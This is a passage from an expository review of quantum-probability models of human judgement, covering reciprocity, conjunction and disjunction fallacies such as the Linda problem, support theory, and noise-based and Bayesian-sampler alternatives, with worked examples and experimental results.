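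They warn that "interference" in this sense need not involve a superposition, and the example supports this. A classical model in which each answer changes the respondent's state reproduces every figure in the table. The respondent starts with a 0.958 chance of saying yes to A and a 0.70 chance of saying yes to B. After any answer, the respondent repeats it if the same question comes next and tosses a fair coin if the other question does. The model works because a projection onto a line erases everything about the earlier state except the last answer.

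### Reciprocity

That loss of memory has a consequence that researchers can test. Suppose yes to A and yes to B are both lines, with unit vectors a and b. After yes to A, the state is a, wherever it was before, so the probability of yes to B is the squared inner product of a and b. After yes to B, the state is b, and the probability of yes to A is the same squared inner product. It follows that

P(B given A) = P(A given B)

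Physicists call this the law of reciprocity. By Bayes' theorem, it holds in classical probability only when P(A) equals P(B), or when both conditional probabilities are zero. The office worker example violates it, because half of the city dwellers cycle but three quarters of the cyclists live in the city, so no quantum model with one-dimensional answers could describe that example.

For two yes-or-no questions in a plane, the constraint is tighter still. The lines for the two no answers meet at the same angle as the lines for the two yes answers. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derive what they call the Grand Reciprocity equations:

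P(B given A) = P(A given B) = P(not B given not A) = P(not A given not B)

The other four conditional probabilities each equal 1 minus this number, so one number determines all eight. The initial state doesn't appear in the equations, so they also hold for a group of people who start in different states but have the same axes. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues find that most of the existing survey data they examine violate the equations.

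When people's axes differ, the result still holds for the average of their individual conditional probabilities, but a poll doesn't measure that average. Suppose half of the respondents say yes to A with probability 0.9, and a yes to A leads to a yes to B with probability 0.8. For the other half, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Each person obeys reciprocity, yet 74 per cent of those who say yes to A then say yes to B, while only 26 per cent of those who say no to A then say no to B. A failure of reciprocity in pooled answers therefore rules out a single set of axes for everyone, but not one-dimensional answers in each individual.

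Reciprocity can fail when an answer is represented by a subspace larger than a line, because the state after that answer still depends on the state before it. In three dimensions, let B be the plane through the x and y axes, and let A be the line halfway between the x and z axes. After a yes to A, the person's state lies on this line, at 45 degrees to the plane, so P(B given A) is ½. P(A given B) depends on the initial state. If that state is (0, 0.8, 0.6), a yes to B moves it to the y axis, which is at right angles to A, so P(A given B) is 0. If the initial state is nearer the x axis, P(A given B) can be as high as ½.

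Most advocates of quantum models regard the one-dimensional versions as illustrations and use larger subspaces for real data. Pothos and Busemeyer, for instance, describe a one-dimensional subspace as an elementary emotion and "happiness" as a larger subspace that contains several. Using larger subspaces avoids the failed test but adds adjustable parameters. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues suggest that if elementary states exist, researchers could test the models by asking about those states directly, since reciprocity should hold for such questions. The difficulty is finding questions that are elementary in this sense. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) applies the same equations to the Linda problem, where a one-dimensional model that fits the ratings also predicts how people would answer the two questions one after the other.

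### Two kinds of conjunction

In the example, "A yes, then B no" has a probability of 0.48, although B no on its own has a probability of only 0.30. The Linda problem shows the same pattern, in which people judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. The sequential conjunction allows this, but the lattice conjunction does not, because its probability cannot exceed that of either part.

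The first says that a lattice conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Let R be the projection onto "A and B". Because this subspace lies inside A, projecting onto A first changes nothing, so Rψ = RPψ. A projection never lengthens a vector, so ‖RPψ‖ is at most ‖Pψ‖. Squaring both sides shows that the probability of "A and B" is at most the probability of A. The same argument with Q in place of P gives the result for B.

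The second inequality concerns the law of total probability:

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) ≤ P(A)

"A and B" lies inside B, and "A and not B" lies inside "not B", so the two subspaces are at right angles. By Pythagoras, their probabilities add up to the probability of their span. Both subspaces lie inside A, so their span does too, and it can't be more probable than A. The sum equals the probability of A in every state only if the span is the whole of A, as the distributive law requires.

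In the example, each axis for A meets each axis for B only at the origin, so all four lattice conjunctions have probability 0. Both inequalities hold, since 0 is below 0.30 and 0 + 0 is below 0.958. The earlier three-dimensional example is less extreme. There, B is the plane through x and z, and A is the plane through z and the diagonal between x and y. For the state (0.6, 0, 0.8), P(A) is 0.82. "A and B" is the z axis, with probability 0.64, and "A and not B" has probability 0, so their sum is 0.18 less than P(A).

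In a sequential conjunction, "A, then B" is never more probable than A, because applying Q can't lengthen the vector Pψ, but it can be more probable than B. When A comes first, P(A, then B) + P(A, then not B) equals P(A). When B comes first, P(B, then A) + P(not B, then A) can be higher or lower than P(A). For example, the sum for yes to A is 0.50, compared with 0.958 when A is asked directly, and the sum for no to A is 0.50, compared with 0.042.

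| | Lattice conjunction | Sequential conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on order | Never | If the projections do not commute |
| More probable than a part | Never | Possibly, but only than the second part |
| Sum over both answers to B, compared with P(A) | Equal or lower | Equal with A first; higher, lower or equal with B first |

"Or" also has a lattice definition and a sequential one. In the lattice, "A or B" is the span of A and B, which contains both, so it is never less probable than either. Busemeyer and colleagues use the sequential definition, in which the probability of "A or B" is 1 minus the probability of answering no to both questions in turn. In the example, if the person considers B first, "A yes or B yes" has a probability of 0.85, which is less than the 0.958 for "A yes" alone.

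Ozawa and Khrennikov point out that the lattice conjunction exists for any two projections. It is of no use here, because in the example it gives every pair of answers a probability of zero. Advocates sometimes present the sequential definition as the only one available, and Pothos and Busemeyer say that it is impossible to define a single question about the conjunction of incompatible questions. The sequential conjunction is not a proposition of quantum logic, because a nonzero proposition is certain in some state, while "A yes, then B no" can never have a probability above ½ at an angle of 45 degrees, whatever the person's initial state.

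In *A Quantum Probability-theoretic account of human judgment using Positive-Operator-Valued Measures*, Miyadera and Phillips (2012) propose another definition of "and", which takes a weighted average of the probabilities for the two question orders. With equal weights, "A yes and B no" in the example has a probability of 0.31, slightly above the 0.30 for B no. They also prove that no definition of this general type can restore the classical sums for incompatible questions. If P(A and B) + P(A and not B) equals P(A) in every state, and the corresponding equation for B also holds, then the projections commute, which means the questions are compatible. The sequential conjunction satisfies only one of these equations, and the lattice conjunction satisfies neither.

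With their averaged conjunction, the probabilities of the four combinations of answers still sum to 1. They no longer do when Busemeyer and colleagues assume that people consider the more likely event first, because the order then changes from one combination to the next. In the example, the four probabilities would sum to 1.46. That total would make no sense for successive answers in a poll, but people's separate estimates need not sum to 1, so an experimenter could check whether their total exceeds it.

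## Estimates of conjunctions and disjunctions

The conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than A alone or B alone, was among the first errors of judgement that researchers described with a quantum model. A single person can commit it, so the main doubt about the evidence is whether participants understood the statements as the experimenter meant them.

### The Linda study and its controls

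In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 study, participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a student she majored in philosophy, cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked eight statements about her present job and activities by probability. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". In the most direct version, 142 students saw only these two statements, and 85 per cent chose the conjunction as more probable.

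Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was representativeness, meaning that people judge how typical Linda is of each group. As *The conjunction fallacy and interference effects* (2007) points out, people can reasonably find Linda more typical of feminist bank tellers than of bank tellers, but it is a mistake to rank the probabilities in the same order.

Some participants may have made no mistake, because "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" can suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist, which could well be less probable than a feminist one. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, review the studies that tried to prevent this reading. Some experimenters added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, so that "bank teller" would keep its literal meaning, but most of these studies still found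 a fallacy. Others asked for counts, such as how many Scandinavians have blond hair and how many have both blond hair and blue eyes. These versions made errors less common but seldom eliminated them.

Experimenters can avoid the word "probability" by asking people to choose between bets. Busemeyer and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Sides and others, in which participants preferred a bet that "cigarette tax will increase and teenage smoking will decrease" to a bet that teenage smoking will decrease. The first bet can win only if the second would also win. This result also counts against the idea that people reverse the conditional probability and report how likely Linda's description would be if the statement were true. That probability can be higher for a conjunction without violating any rule of probability, but the cigarette bet involves no such description.

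Training reduces the errors more than rewording the question does. In a 2008 study by Nilsson, the errors disappeared once people had directly experienced how often the two events occurred together.

### When "or" seems less likely than one of its parts

The disjunction fallacy is to judge "A or B" less probable than A or B alone. Carlson and Yates documented it in 1989, and the Linda story can produce it together with the conjunction fallacy. Morier and Borgida (1984) obtained these average estimates, each from 64 judgements:

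| Statement | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.83 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.60 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.36 |
| Bank teller | 0.26 |

By the classical rules, the "or" statement should receive at least 0.83 and the "and" statement at most 0.26. Both errors are largest when one statement is likely and the other is not, as the averages from Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991) for "and" and from Fisk (2002) for "or" show. Each cell gives the likelier statement, the less likely one and their combination:

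| | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely | 0.28, 0.19, **0.18** | 0.36, 0.14, **0.27** |
| One likely, one unlikely | 0.77, 0.23, **0.38** | 0.73, 0.23, **0.59** |
| Both likely | 0.76, 0.69, **0.67** | 0.80, 0.62, **0.75** |

An old explanation is that people take a weighted average of the two estimates. Morier and Borgida's numbers fit if "feminist" has a weight of about 0.18 in the conjunction and 0.60 in the disjunction. However, an average does not depend on how the statements are related. It predicts errors just as large for two statements that exclude each other, but experimenters find much smaller errors there. It also implies that if "A and X" is judged more likely than "B and X", then "A and Y" must be judged more likely than "B and Y", and Miyamoto, Gonzalez and Tu found reversals of this order in 1995.

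### The quantum account

Busemeyer and colleagues treat "feminist" and "bank teller" as incompatible, so in their model a person judges them one at a time, starting with the more likely one. They suggest that the more likely statement comes to mind faster because it fits the story better, and that people tend to look first for what they expect to confirm. If one event causes the other, as with the cigarette tax, the researchers assume that people start with the cause.

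Projecting onto the feminist subspace discards many details of Linda's story. Those details make Linda hard to picture as a bank teller, harder than a feminist in general.

Write F for "feminist" and B for "bank teller". The interference formula from the previous section gives:

P(B) = P(F, then B) + P(not F, then B) + interference term

The fallacy therefore occurs exactly when the interference term is negative and larger in size than P(not F, then B). Busemeyer and colleagues argue that the term should be negative because the story makes it hard to think of Linda as a bank teller. This argument is plausible but comes close to assuming the result, and the theory does not derive the term's sign or size from the wording of the story.

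The same mechanism yields the disjunction fallacy. To judge "feminist or bank teller", a person works out the probability that Linda is neither, starting with the likelier denial, "not a bank teller":

P(F or B) = 1 − P(not B, then not F)

The model's probability for "B or F" is below P(F) exactly when P(not B, then not F) exceeds P(not F). In the model, the disjunction fallacy is therefore a conjunction fallacy about "not B" and "not F".

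### Linda in two dimensions

Tull and Ozawa present a model from Busemeyer and Bruza's textbook that needs only a plane. The horizontal axis is "feminist" and the vertical axis is "not feminist". The coordinates place the state of mind 9 degrees below the horizontal axis and the "bank teller" line 72 degrees above it. The probability of each step is the squared cosine of the angle crossed:

- Bank teller directly: the angle is 81 degrees, so P(B) = 0.024.
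- Feminist, then bank teller: the angles are 9 and 72 degrees, so the probability is 0.976 × 0.095 = 0.093.
- Not feminist, then bank teller: the angles are 81 and 18 degrees, so the probability is 0.024 × 0.905 = 0.022.

The probabilities of the two indirect routes to "bank teller" add up to 0.115, and an interference term of −0.091 reduces this to 0.024, the probability of reaching it directly. The route through "feminist" alone is almost four times as probable as the direct one.

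The values 0.024 and 0.093, which Tull and Ozawa label as data from the Linda experiment, are better read as illustrative. They follow from choosing two round-number angles, and both are far below the averages experimenters have reported.

A two-dimensional model can come closer to real estimates. If it has to match Morier and Borgida's averages of 0.83 for "feminist" and 0.36 for the conjunction, real coordinates allow P(B) to be only about 0.08 or 0.83. Complex amplitudes allow any value in between, including the observed 0.26. Fitting these three averages fixes the model's three adjustable quantities, so the fourth average, for "feminist or bank teller", is a prediction. By reciprocity, P(not F given not B) equals P(B given F), which is 0.36/0.83, or 0.43. The probability that Linda is neither is then 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32, which gives 0.68 for the disjunction, compared with an observed average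 of 0.60. The model correctly predicts a disjunction fallacy but underestimates its size, at least if one treats the averages as the estimates of a single typical person.

### What the model rules out

In the model, a sequential conjunction is never more probable than its first part, so the model cannot produce double conjunction fallacies, in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than either A or B alone. *Testing Quantum Models of Conjunction Fallacy on the World Wide Web* (2016) and *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) both treat this as a shortcoming, and the 2016 paper favours a different quantum approach, in which combining two concepts creates a new meaning. Busemeyer and colleagues reply that double fallacies are rare and occur mainly when both statements are very likely. All three estimates are then close together, so a little random error can put them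 in the wrong order.

The model also predicts no fallacy for a statement and its own denial, since projecting onto one and then the other gives zero. This fits the small errors for exclusive statements better than averaging does. For other pairs, the model predicts a fallacy only if accepting the likelier statement makes the other more probable. Fisk found that such a link generally makes conjunction errors more frequent, which supports the prediction only partly, because the model predicts no fallacy without the link.

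Order effects provide the most demanding test. Since P(B, then F) can't exceed P(B), it follows that:

P(F, then B) − P(B, then F) ≥ P(F, then B) − P(B)

The right-hand side is the size of the fallacy, so the order effect must be at least as large as the fallacy it is meant to explain, whatever the dimension of the space. For Morier and Borgida's averages, the order effect must be at least ten percentage points. *Testing Quantum Models of Conjunction Fallacy on the World Wide Web* reports that some situations produce a fallacy but order effects too small to account for it.

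Busemeyer and colleagues point to experiments that varied the order of the estimates. In a 2003 study by Stolarz-Fantino and others, participants who rated the conjunction first gave it an average probability of 0.26 and the unlikely statement 0.18. Those who rated the unlikely statement first gave it 0.14 and the conjunction 0.17, a difference that was not significant. On the quantum account, the second group considered the unlikely statement first when judging the conjunction, and the model does not allow a fallacy in that order. But people who have just given a low estimate may also keep the next one close to it.

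The model's predictions depend on the rule for deciding which statements are incompatible. People commit the fallacy almost as often when the statements concern two strangers as when they concern one person, as in "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz for a hobby". Busemeyer and colleagues call these statements incompatible because nobody has experience of the combination. Pothos and Busemeyer later proposed a rule of thumb by which the statements seem compatible, since an opinion about Linda should hardly affect one about Bill, and the model would then predict no fallacy.

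### Evidential support

Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and their colleagues propose that people respond to how strongly the description supports a statement, not to how probable it makes the statement. In Bayesian terms, evidence supports a statement if it raises the statement's probability.

Suppose that among 1,000 women of Linda's age, 20 are bank tellers and 5 of those are feminists. Among 1,000 women who also fit her description, perhaps 10 are bank tellers and 8 of those are feminists. The description lowers the probability of "bank teller" from 2 to 1 per cent and raises that of "feminist bank teller" from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent. It therefore supports the conjunction and counts against "bank teller", although the conjunction is still less probable. Someone who reports how strongly the description supports each statement, instead of how probable the statement is, will commit the conjunction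 fallacy even if their underlying beliefs obey every rule of classical probability.

The two accounts differ over statements that are probable regardless of the description. Linda almost certainly owns a telephone, but nothing in her description supports it, so the support account predicts no fallacy for "bank teller and owns a telephone". A quantum modeller can get the same result by assuming that the two statements are compatible, but this is a separate assumption.

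The support account also covers cases in which neither part of a conjunction is likely. People told only that K. is a Russian woman tend to overestimate the chance that she lives in New York and is an interpreter. Each part is improbable, but her nationality fits the combination. The quantum model also allows a conjunction fallacy here, provided that accepting one part makes the other much more probable.

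Tentori and her colleagues report experiments that support their account, and *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* counts it among the most promising. The account has more difficulty explaining the bets, since someone with money at stake has good reason to care about probability.

### Asking the two questions openly

According to the quantum account, a person judging "feminist and bank teller" silently answers two yes-or-no questions. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci asked 1,152 French students such questions openly. They used Linda, K. and two other scenarios known to produce the fallacy: Bill, who may be an accountant and may play jazz, and Mr F., who may be over 55 and may have had a heart attack. Different scenarios, payments and formats made seven tasks. In each task, about half of the students answered the questions in one order and the rest in the other.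 In the Linda task without payment, the answers were:

| | "Bank teller" asked first | "Feminist" asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 7 | 5 |
| Yes to "feminist" only | 86 | 57 |
| Yes to "bank teller" only | 6 | 8 |
| No to both | 68 | 117 |
| Students | 167 | 187 |

All seven tasks violated the Grand Reciprocity equations, a failure that models with larger subspaces avoid.

Any quantum explanation of the fallacy needs order effects, even if it uses larger subspaces. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci found a significant order effect in only two tasks. In two others, including K., they had enough data to conclude that the share of yes answers to each question shifted by less than ten percentage points. In K., 9 per cent of students said yes to both questions in one order and 7 per cent in the other. Taken at face value, these figures and the bound derived above imply that projection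 could explain a fallacy of only about two percentage points.

The unpaid Linda task had a clear order effect, but it violated the QQ equality, which every projective model satisfies. The two answers disagreed for 55 per cent of students when "bank teller" came first and for 35 per cent when "feminist" came first. In the other six tasks, deviations from the equality were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

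If the model explains the fallacy, a larger share of students should say yes to "feminist" and then to "bank teller" than say yes to "bank teller" when it comes first. In the table, the shares were 5 of 187 (3 per cent) and 13 of 167 (8 per cent) respectively, so the prediction fails. For the less likely statement, the prediction also fails in five of the other tasks. The exception is the paid Linda task, where the figures were 4 of 147 and 2 of 155. Differences between students cannot explain these failures, because if the inequality held for each student, it would also hold for the group.

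Defenders of the quantum account can best reply that yes-or-no answers and probability estimates measure different things. Only 33 per cent of the students who were asked the "feminist" question first answered yes, while Morier and Borgida's participants put the probability at 0.83. The gap may be partly because the two groups came from different countries and decades, but people may also need to be fairly confident before they say yes. The students also did not rank the conjunction, so the experiment does not show that they would have committed the fallacy.

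This reply weakens the appeal of the quantum account, much of which comes from using one set of principles for both estimates and successive answers. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci chose their test for that reason. Huang and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the 2011 model, now accept that it described only the underlying probabilities, and they add a process that turns beliefs into responses.

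Many students answered about several scenarios in a row, which is open to criticism. The experimenters justified this by saying that quantum models treat questions about Linda and Bill as compatible, but the 2011 model treats them as incompatible to explain the fallacy about two strangers. The unpaid Linda task avoids the problem because those students answered about Linda alone.

### Classical models of the same estimates

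The conjunction fallacy rules out a classical Bayesian model only if the model assumes that people report their probabilities accurately. People with classical beliefs could still commit the fallacy if they reported support instead of probability, or if random noise affected their reports, as the next section examines.

It also does not exclude a classical state-changing model. Tull and Ozawa remark that two numbers, one for the single statement and one for the conjunction, hardly constrain a model. Their figures fit a person who first gives "bank teller" a probability of 0.024, then raises it to 0.095 after accepting "feminist" with probability 0.976. Multiplying 0.976 by 0.095 again gives 0.093 for the conjunction, using only ordinary probabilities.

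The lattice conjunction cannot produce the fallacy, so the quantum explanation depends on projective update. Estimates alone do not show whether people update this way. A more informative experiment would have the same people estimate the conjunction and, on another occasion, answer the two questions in each order. If their order effect were smaller than their fallacy, projection could not fully explain the fallacy.

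## Estimates tested against the law of total probability

To test the law of total probability on estimates, an experimenter needs three numbers from each participant, which give the surplus:

surplus = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A)

The surplus is zero in classical probability, and zero or negative with lattice conjunctions. With sequential conjunctions, it is zero if the person considers A first, but can be positive or negative if the person considers B first.

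Averaging people's estimates can't create a violation here, unlike in tests of the conditional-probability rule. The surplus involves only addition and subtraction, so if nobody's surplus is positive, the average can't be positive either. Experimenters find average surpluses of 0.2 or more, so people's estimates break the classical rule in the direction that the lattice conjunction forbids. Several theories predict a positive surplus, and most of them keep the distributive law.

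### Unpacking effects and support theory

People's separate estimates of the probability that a death was due to heart disease, cancer or other natural causes usually add up to more than their estimate for natural causes as a whole. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, and the gap grows with the number of parts the category is divided into. But when there are only two alternatives, which exclude each other and cover every possibility, the two estimates usually sum to about 1, a pattern known as binary complementarity.

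Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain these findings. In their theory, people attach a degree of support, s, to the description of an event rather than to the event itself. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of an event brings to mind possibilities that the general description leaves out, so the parts together have at least as much support as the whole. Suppose "natural cause" has a support of 6 and its alternative 4, which gives a probability of 0.6. If heart disease has a support of 3 against 7, cancer 2 against 8, and other natural causes 3 against 7, the three estimates are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8.

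"A and B" and "A and not B" together unpack A, so support theory predicts a surplus of zero or more. Events can still be ordinary sets that obey the distributive law, because the theory allows two descriptions of the same set to receive different support.

Binary complementarity is built into the formula, since the shares of A and B always sum to 1. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, object that unpacking alone does not explain complementarity, which Tversky and Koehler had to assume separately.

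### A failed sum with the distributive law intact

The mathematical psychologist Louis Narens has studied event structures that are not Boolean but still obey the distributive law. In one kind, the events are the open sets of a topology, and "not B" is the largest event that does not overlap B. "B or not B" can then omit some outcomes.

Suppose that, of the 40 cyclists among the 100 office workers, 25 clearly live in the city, 10 clearly live elsewhere, and 5 live in suburbs that count as neither. "Lives in the city" and its negation cover only the clear cases, so P(A and B) is 0.25 and P(A and not B) is 0.10. Their sum is 0.35, while P(A) is 0.40, so the surplus is −0.05.

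The distributive law still holds, because "A and (B or not B)" and "(A and B) or (A and not B)" contain the same 35 cyclists. The law of excluded middle fails, because "B or not B" does not cover everything. A negative surplus would therefore fit quantum logic without showing that people's logic is non-distributive.

### How random errors produce a surplus

Costello, a computer scientist, and Watts, a mathematical physicist, assume the opposite, that people's underlying probabilities obey every rule of classical probability. In their model, a person estimates P(A) by recalling some instances and taking the share in which A occurred as the estimate. The person misreads each instance with a small probability d, mistaking A for "not A" or the reverse.

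Of the instances that truly contain A, the person counts a share of 1 − d. Of the others, the person wrongly counts a share of d. The mean estimate is therefore:

(1 − d) × P(A) + d × (1 − P(A)) = (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

Random errors thus pull estimates systematically towards one half. If d is 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 gives a mean estimate of 0.82, and a true probability of 0.1 gives 0.18.

Each term in a sum of estimates brings its own d. In the surplus, two terms have a plus sign and one has a minus sign. The true probabilities cancel, so the mean surplus is d. The same calculation for the addition law, which has two terms of each sign, gives a mean of zero:

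P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

For the office workers in the original table, with d at 0.1, the mean estimates are 0.42 for cycling, 0.34 for cycling and living in the city, and 0.18 for cycling and living elsewhere. The surplus is 0.34 + 0.18 − 0.42 = 0.10. The mean estimates are 0.58 for living in the city and 0.66 for cycling or living in the city, and 0.42 + 0.58 − 0.34 − 0.66 = 0.

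The model also predicts the findings addressed by support theory. When an event has n exclusive parts, the sum of the estimates for the parts exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1) × d on average, so the unpacking effect grows with n. The estimates for A and "not A" sum to 1 because their errors cancel.

Noise can also produce the conjunction fallacy, since an estimate for "A and B" will sometimes exceed one for B by chance. With a single error rate, though, the mean estimate for the conjunction never exceeds the mean for B, so the fallacy should occur at most about half the time. Costello and Watts later assumed that conjunctions and disjunctions have a slightly higher error rate, d + Δd, because errors about A and B accumulate. This raises the mean estimate of an unlikely conjunction and allows higher fallacy rates. The mean surplus becomes d + 2Δd × (1 − P(A)), which is still positive.

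### Do the errors cancel?

Costello and Watts consider the addition law their best evidence against mental shortcuts. Each of the four estimates is biased, but P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) averages close to zero. If people ignored the rules of probability, there would be no reason to expect the biases to cancel.

One simple shortcut makes the errors in estimates of "A and B" and "A or B" cancel. If people estimate "A and B" as a weighted average, with a weight of ¼ on the likelier statement and ¾ on the less likely one, and swap the weights for "A or B", the two estimates add up to P(A) + P(B), as the addition law requires. Nilsson, Juslin and Winman made the general point in a published commentary that shortcuts can produce surprisingly rational estimates. Averaging also predicts a positive surplus, which with these weights would be 0.45 for the office worker figures for cycling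 (0.40) and living in the city (0.60).

The addition law, which requires P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) to equal zero, does not hold in every set of estimates. Morier and Borgida's averages for Linda give 0.83 + 0.26 − 0.36 − 0.60 = 0.13. The extra noise term Δd allows a deviation of 2Δd × (P(A) + P(B) − 1), but this would be only about 0.02 for these numbers at plausible error rates. Sampling error may explain part of the rest.

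### Four experiments on the noise and quantum models

In *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (2018), Costello, Watts and Fisher tested the noise model against the quantum model that Busemeyer and colleagues published in 2011. They examined several sums that equal zero in classical probability, because the two models predict different patterns of deviation from zero.

If a person considers A first, the quantum model predicts a surplus of zero for A. For B, the interference term I enters twice with opposite signs. It lowers P(A and B) + P(not A and B) − P(B) by I and raises P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) by I. The noise model predicts that both are positive. The table compares these predictions with the lowest and highest averages across pairs of events:

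| Quantity | Noise model | Quantum model, A first | Weather | Causally linked events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | Positive | 0 | 0.20 to 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| P(A and B) + P(not A and B) − P(B) | Positive | −I | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.31 to 0.40 |
| P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | Positive | +I | 0.13 to 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(not A and B) − P(A or B) | Twice as large | 0 | 0.38 to 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.81 |
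| All four conjunctions − 1 | Twice as large | 0 | Not asked | 0.60 to 0.88 |

The weather figures come from 66 participants, who estimated the probability of conditions such as "cloudy", "cloudy and rainy" and "cloudy and not rainy" on a random day in Ireland. Every average surplus was positive, and the mean surplus for A across the nine pairs was 0.26. The published averages also allow a test of the addition law. Subtracting the surplus for A from P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) gives P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which is zero if the law holds. The results ranged from −0.11 to 0.06, with a mean of about −0.04. As the noise model predicts, the estimates followed the addition law more closely than the law of total probability.

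Costello and colleagues also cite as support for the model the fact that the sum with three conjunctions is about twice as large as the others. This adds little, because that sum is by definition the total of the two quantities above it in the table. But it is a good test of the quantum model, because the interference terms cancel when those two quantities are added. Under the quantum model, the sum should therefore be zero whatever the size of the interference and however much people differ.

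That prediction assumes that each person always considers A and B in the same order. The 2011 model uses a fixed order only for causes and effects. For weather conditions, it has people start with the likelier statement, which can make the sum positive. The weather results are therefore weaker evidence against the quantum model than they first appear.

A difficulty remains. If A is more likely than both B and "not B", both conjunctions start with A, and the surplus should be zero. Students in another of the experiments put the probability of cloudy weather at 0.75, and since most rainy days are cloudy, "cloudy" was probably the more likely statement for most participants. Yet splitting "cloudy" by rain gave the largest surplus of all, 0.43.

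Causally linked events provide a cleaner test because the quantum model then fixes the order in which they are considered. Nineteen students in Dublin estimated probabilities for pairs of such events, for example that the government would raise cigarette taxes in October 2014 and that smoking would fall significantly in 2015. They also estimated the probability of every combination of the events and their negations. The probabilities of the four combinations should sum to 1 in both the quantum model and classical probability, but their average total ranged from 1.60 to 1.88. The sample was small, but an excess this large is hard to attribute to chance.

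The two other experiments tested the conjunction fallacy. In one, 83 students judged twelve pairs of weather conditions, and between 37 and 66 per cent committed the fallacy, depending on the pair. The quantum model predicts few fallacies for compatible events, and these pairs should be compatible because people often experience the conditions together. To check compatibility, Costello and colleagues compared estimates of "A and B" from people who found A likelier with those from people who found B likelier. The estimates differed significantly for only one pair, though they admit that this check is indirect.

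In the other experiment, 85 Americans recruited online ranked statements about six people. One scenario concerned a taxi driver who had recently lost his job (A) and might be highly stressed in the next month (B). Under the quantum model, people can rank "A and B" above the effect B, but not above the cause A. Participants ranked "A and B" above the cause in 18 per cent of cases and above the effect in 13 per cent. In the cases where the participant had called A a strong cause of B, both rates were 17 per cent. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that rates this low are consistent with a quantum model with added noise, but such a model would also have to explain the positive sums.

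### How much noise does the model need?

A mean surplus of about 0.25 implies that people misread roughly one instance in four. Costello and colleagues consider this rate unreasonably high, because their earlier simulations worked best with a rate of about 0.1. They point out that a few very large values raised the average in the weather experiment, where the most common value was about 0.1.

This reply is not fully convincing, because the model predicts the mean. Even if error rates vary between people, the mean surplus should match their average error rate, with a small addition for conjunctions. Costello and colleagues simulated participants with d between 0 and 0.25 and Δd between 0 and 0.1. The simulated deviations had a mean of 0.19 and a median of 0.14, compared with about 0.25 and 0.20 in the data. The simulation reproduced the shape of the distribution, but its deviations were too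 small. It came closer for the conjunction fallacy, where simulated rates differed from observed rates by about 7 percentage points on average.

Costello and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence of random errors at any particular rate. The model also treats every estimate as independent, so it does not explain order effects. It can reproduce the findings on evidential support, but only for certain error rates that Costello and colleagues can't yet justify on other grounds.

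### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, predict almost the same average estimates without assuming any misreading. They assume that a person imagines or recalls only a few instances. The proportion of instances that contain A is often extreme in such a small sample. For example, two instances that both contain A would suggest a probability of 1. A sensible person would correct for this by combining the sample with a general expectation that probabilities are not extreme.

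Their model represents this expectation by a symmetric prior distribution, Beta(β, β), which works like β imaginary instances of A and β imaginary instances of "not A". If S of the N sampled instances contain A, the estimate is:

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

If β = 1 and both of two sampled instances are A, the estimate is ¾ rather than 1. Averaged over many samples, S is N × P(A), so the mean estimate is (N × P(A) + β) / (N + 2β). This is the noise model's formula with d equal to β / (N + 2β). A person who samples eight instances with β = 1 therefore has a mean surplus of 0.1, the same as a person who misreads one instance in ten.

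To account for the conjunction fallacy, the Bayesian sampler assumes that conjunctions and disjunctions are harder to imagine, so people sample fewer instances of them and the prior has more influence. This has the same role as the extra error rate Δd in the noise model. The average surplus can't distinguish the two models, although it is an error in the noise model and a side effect, in the Bayesian sampler, of a correction that makes single estimates more accurate.

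The models differ over conditional probabilities and over how individual estimates spread around their mean. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that their model described the mean estimates better, but which model described the spread better depended on the assumed sample size. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to choices, confidence and response times. This later version lets each imagined instance resemble the one before it, but its average estimates are much the same.

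Huang and colleagues object that both classical models pull every estimate towards one half, which implies that people give a noticeable probability even to obvious impossibilities, such as a cat made of cheese flying past the house. They also consider it wasteful that both models require a fresh sample for every estimate. The models require this because a person who reused the same instances for B and for "A and B" could not commit the conjunction fallacy.

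### The quantum sequential sampler

Huang and colleagues' own model, the quantum sequential sampler, separates what people believe from what they report. It represents beliefs as quantum probabilities, with a parameter for the amount of interference. When this parameter is zero, the probabilities are classical. In both this model and the 2011 one, people considering a conjunction start with the more likely statement.

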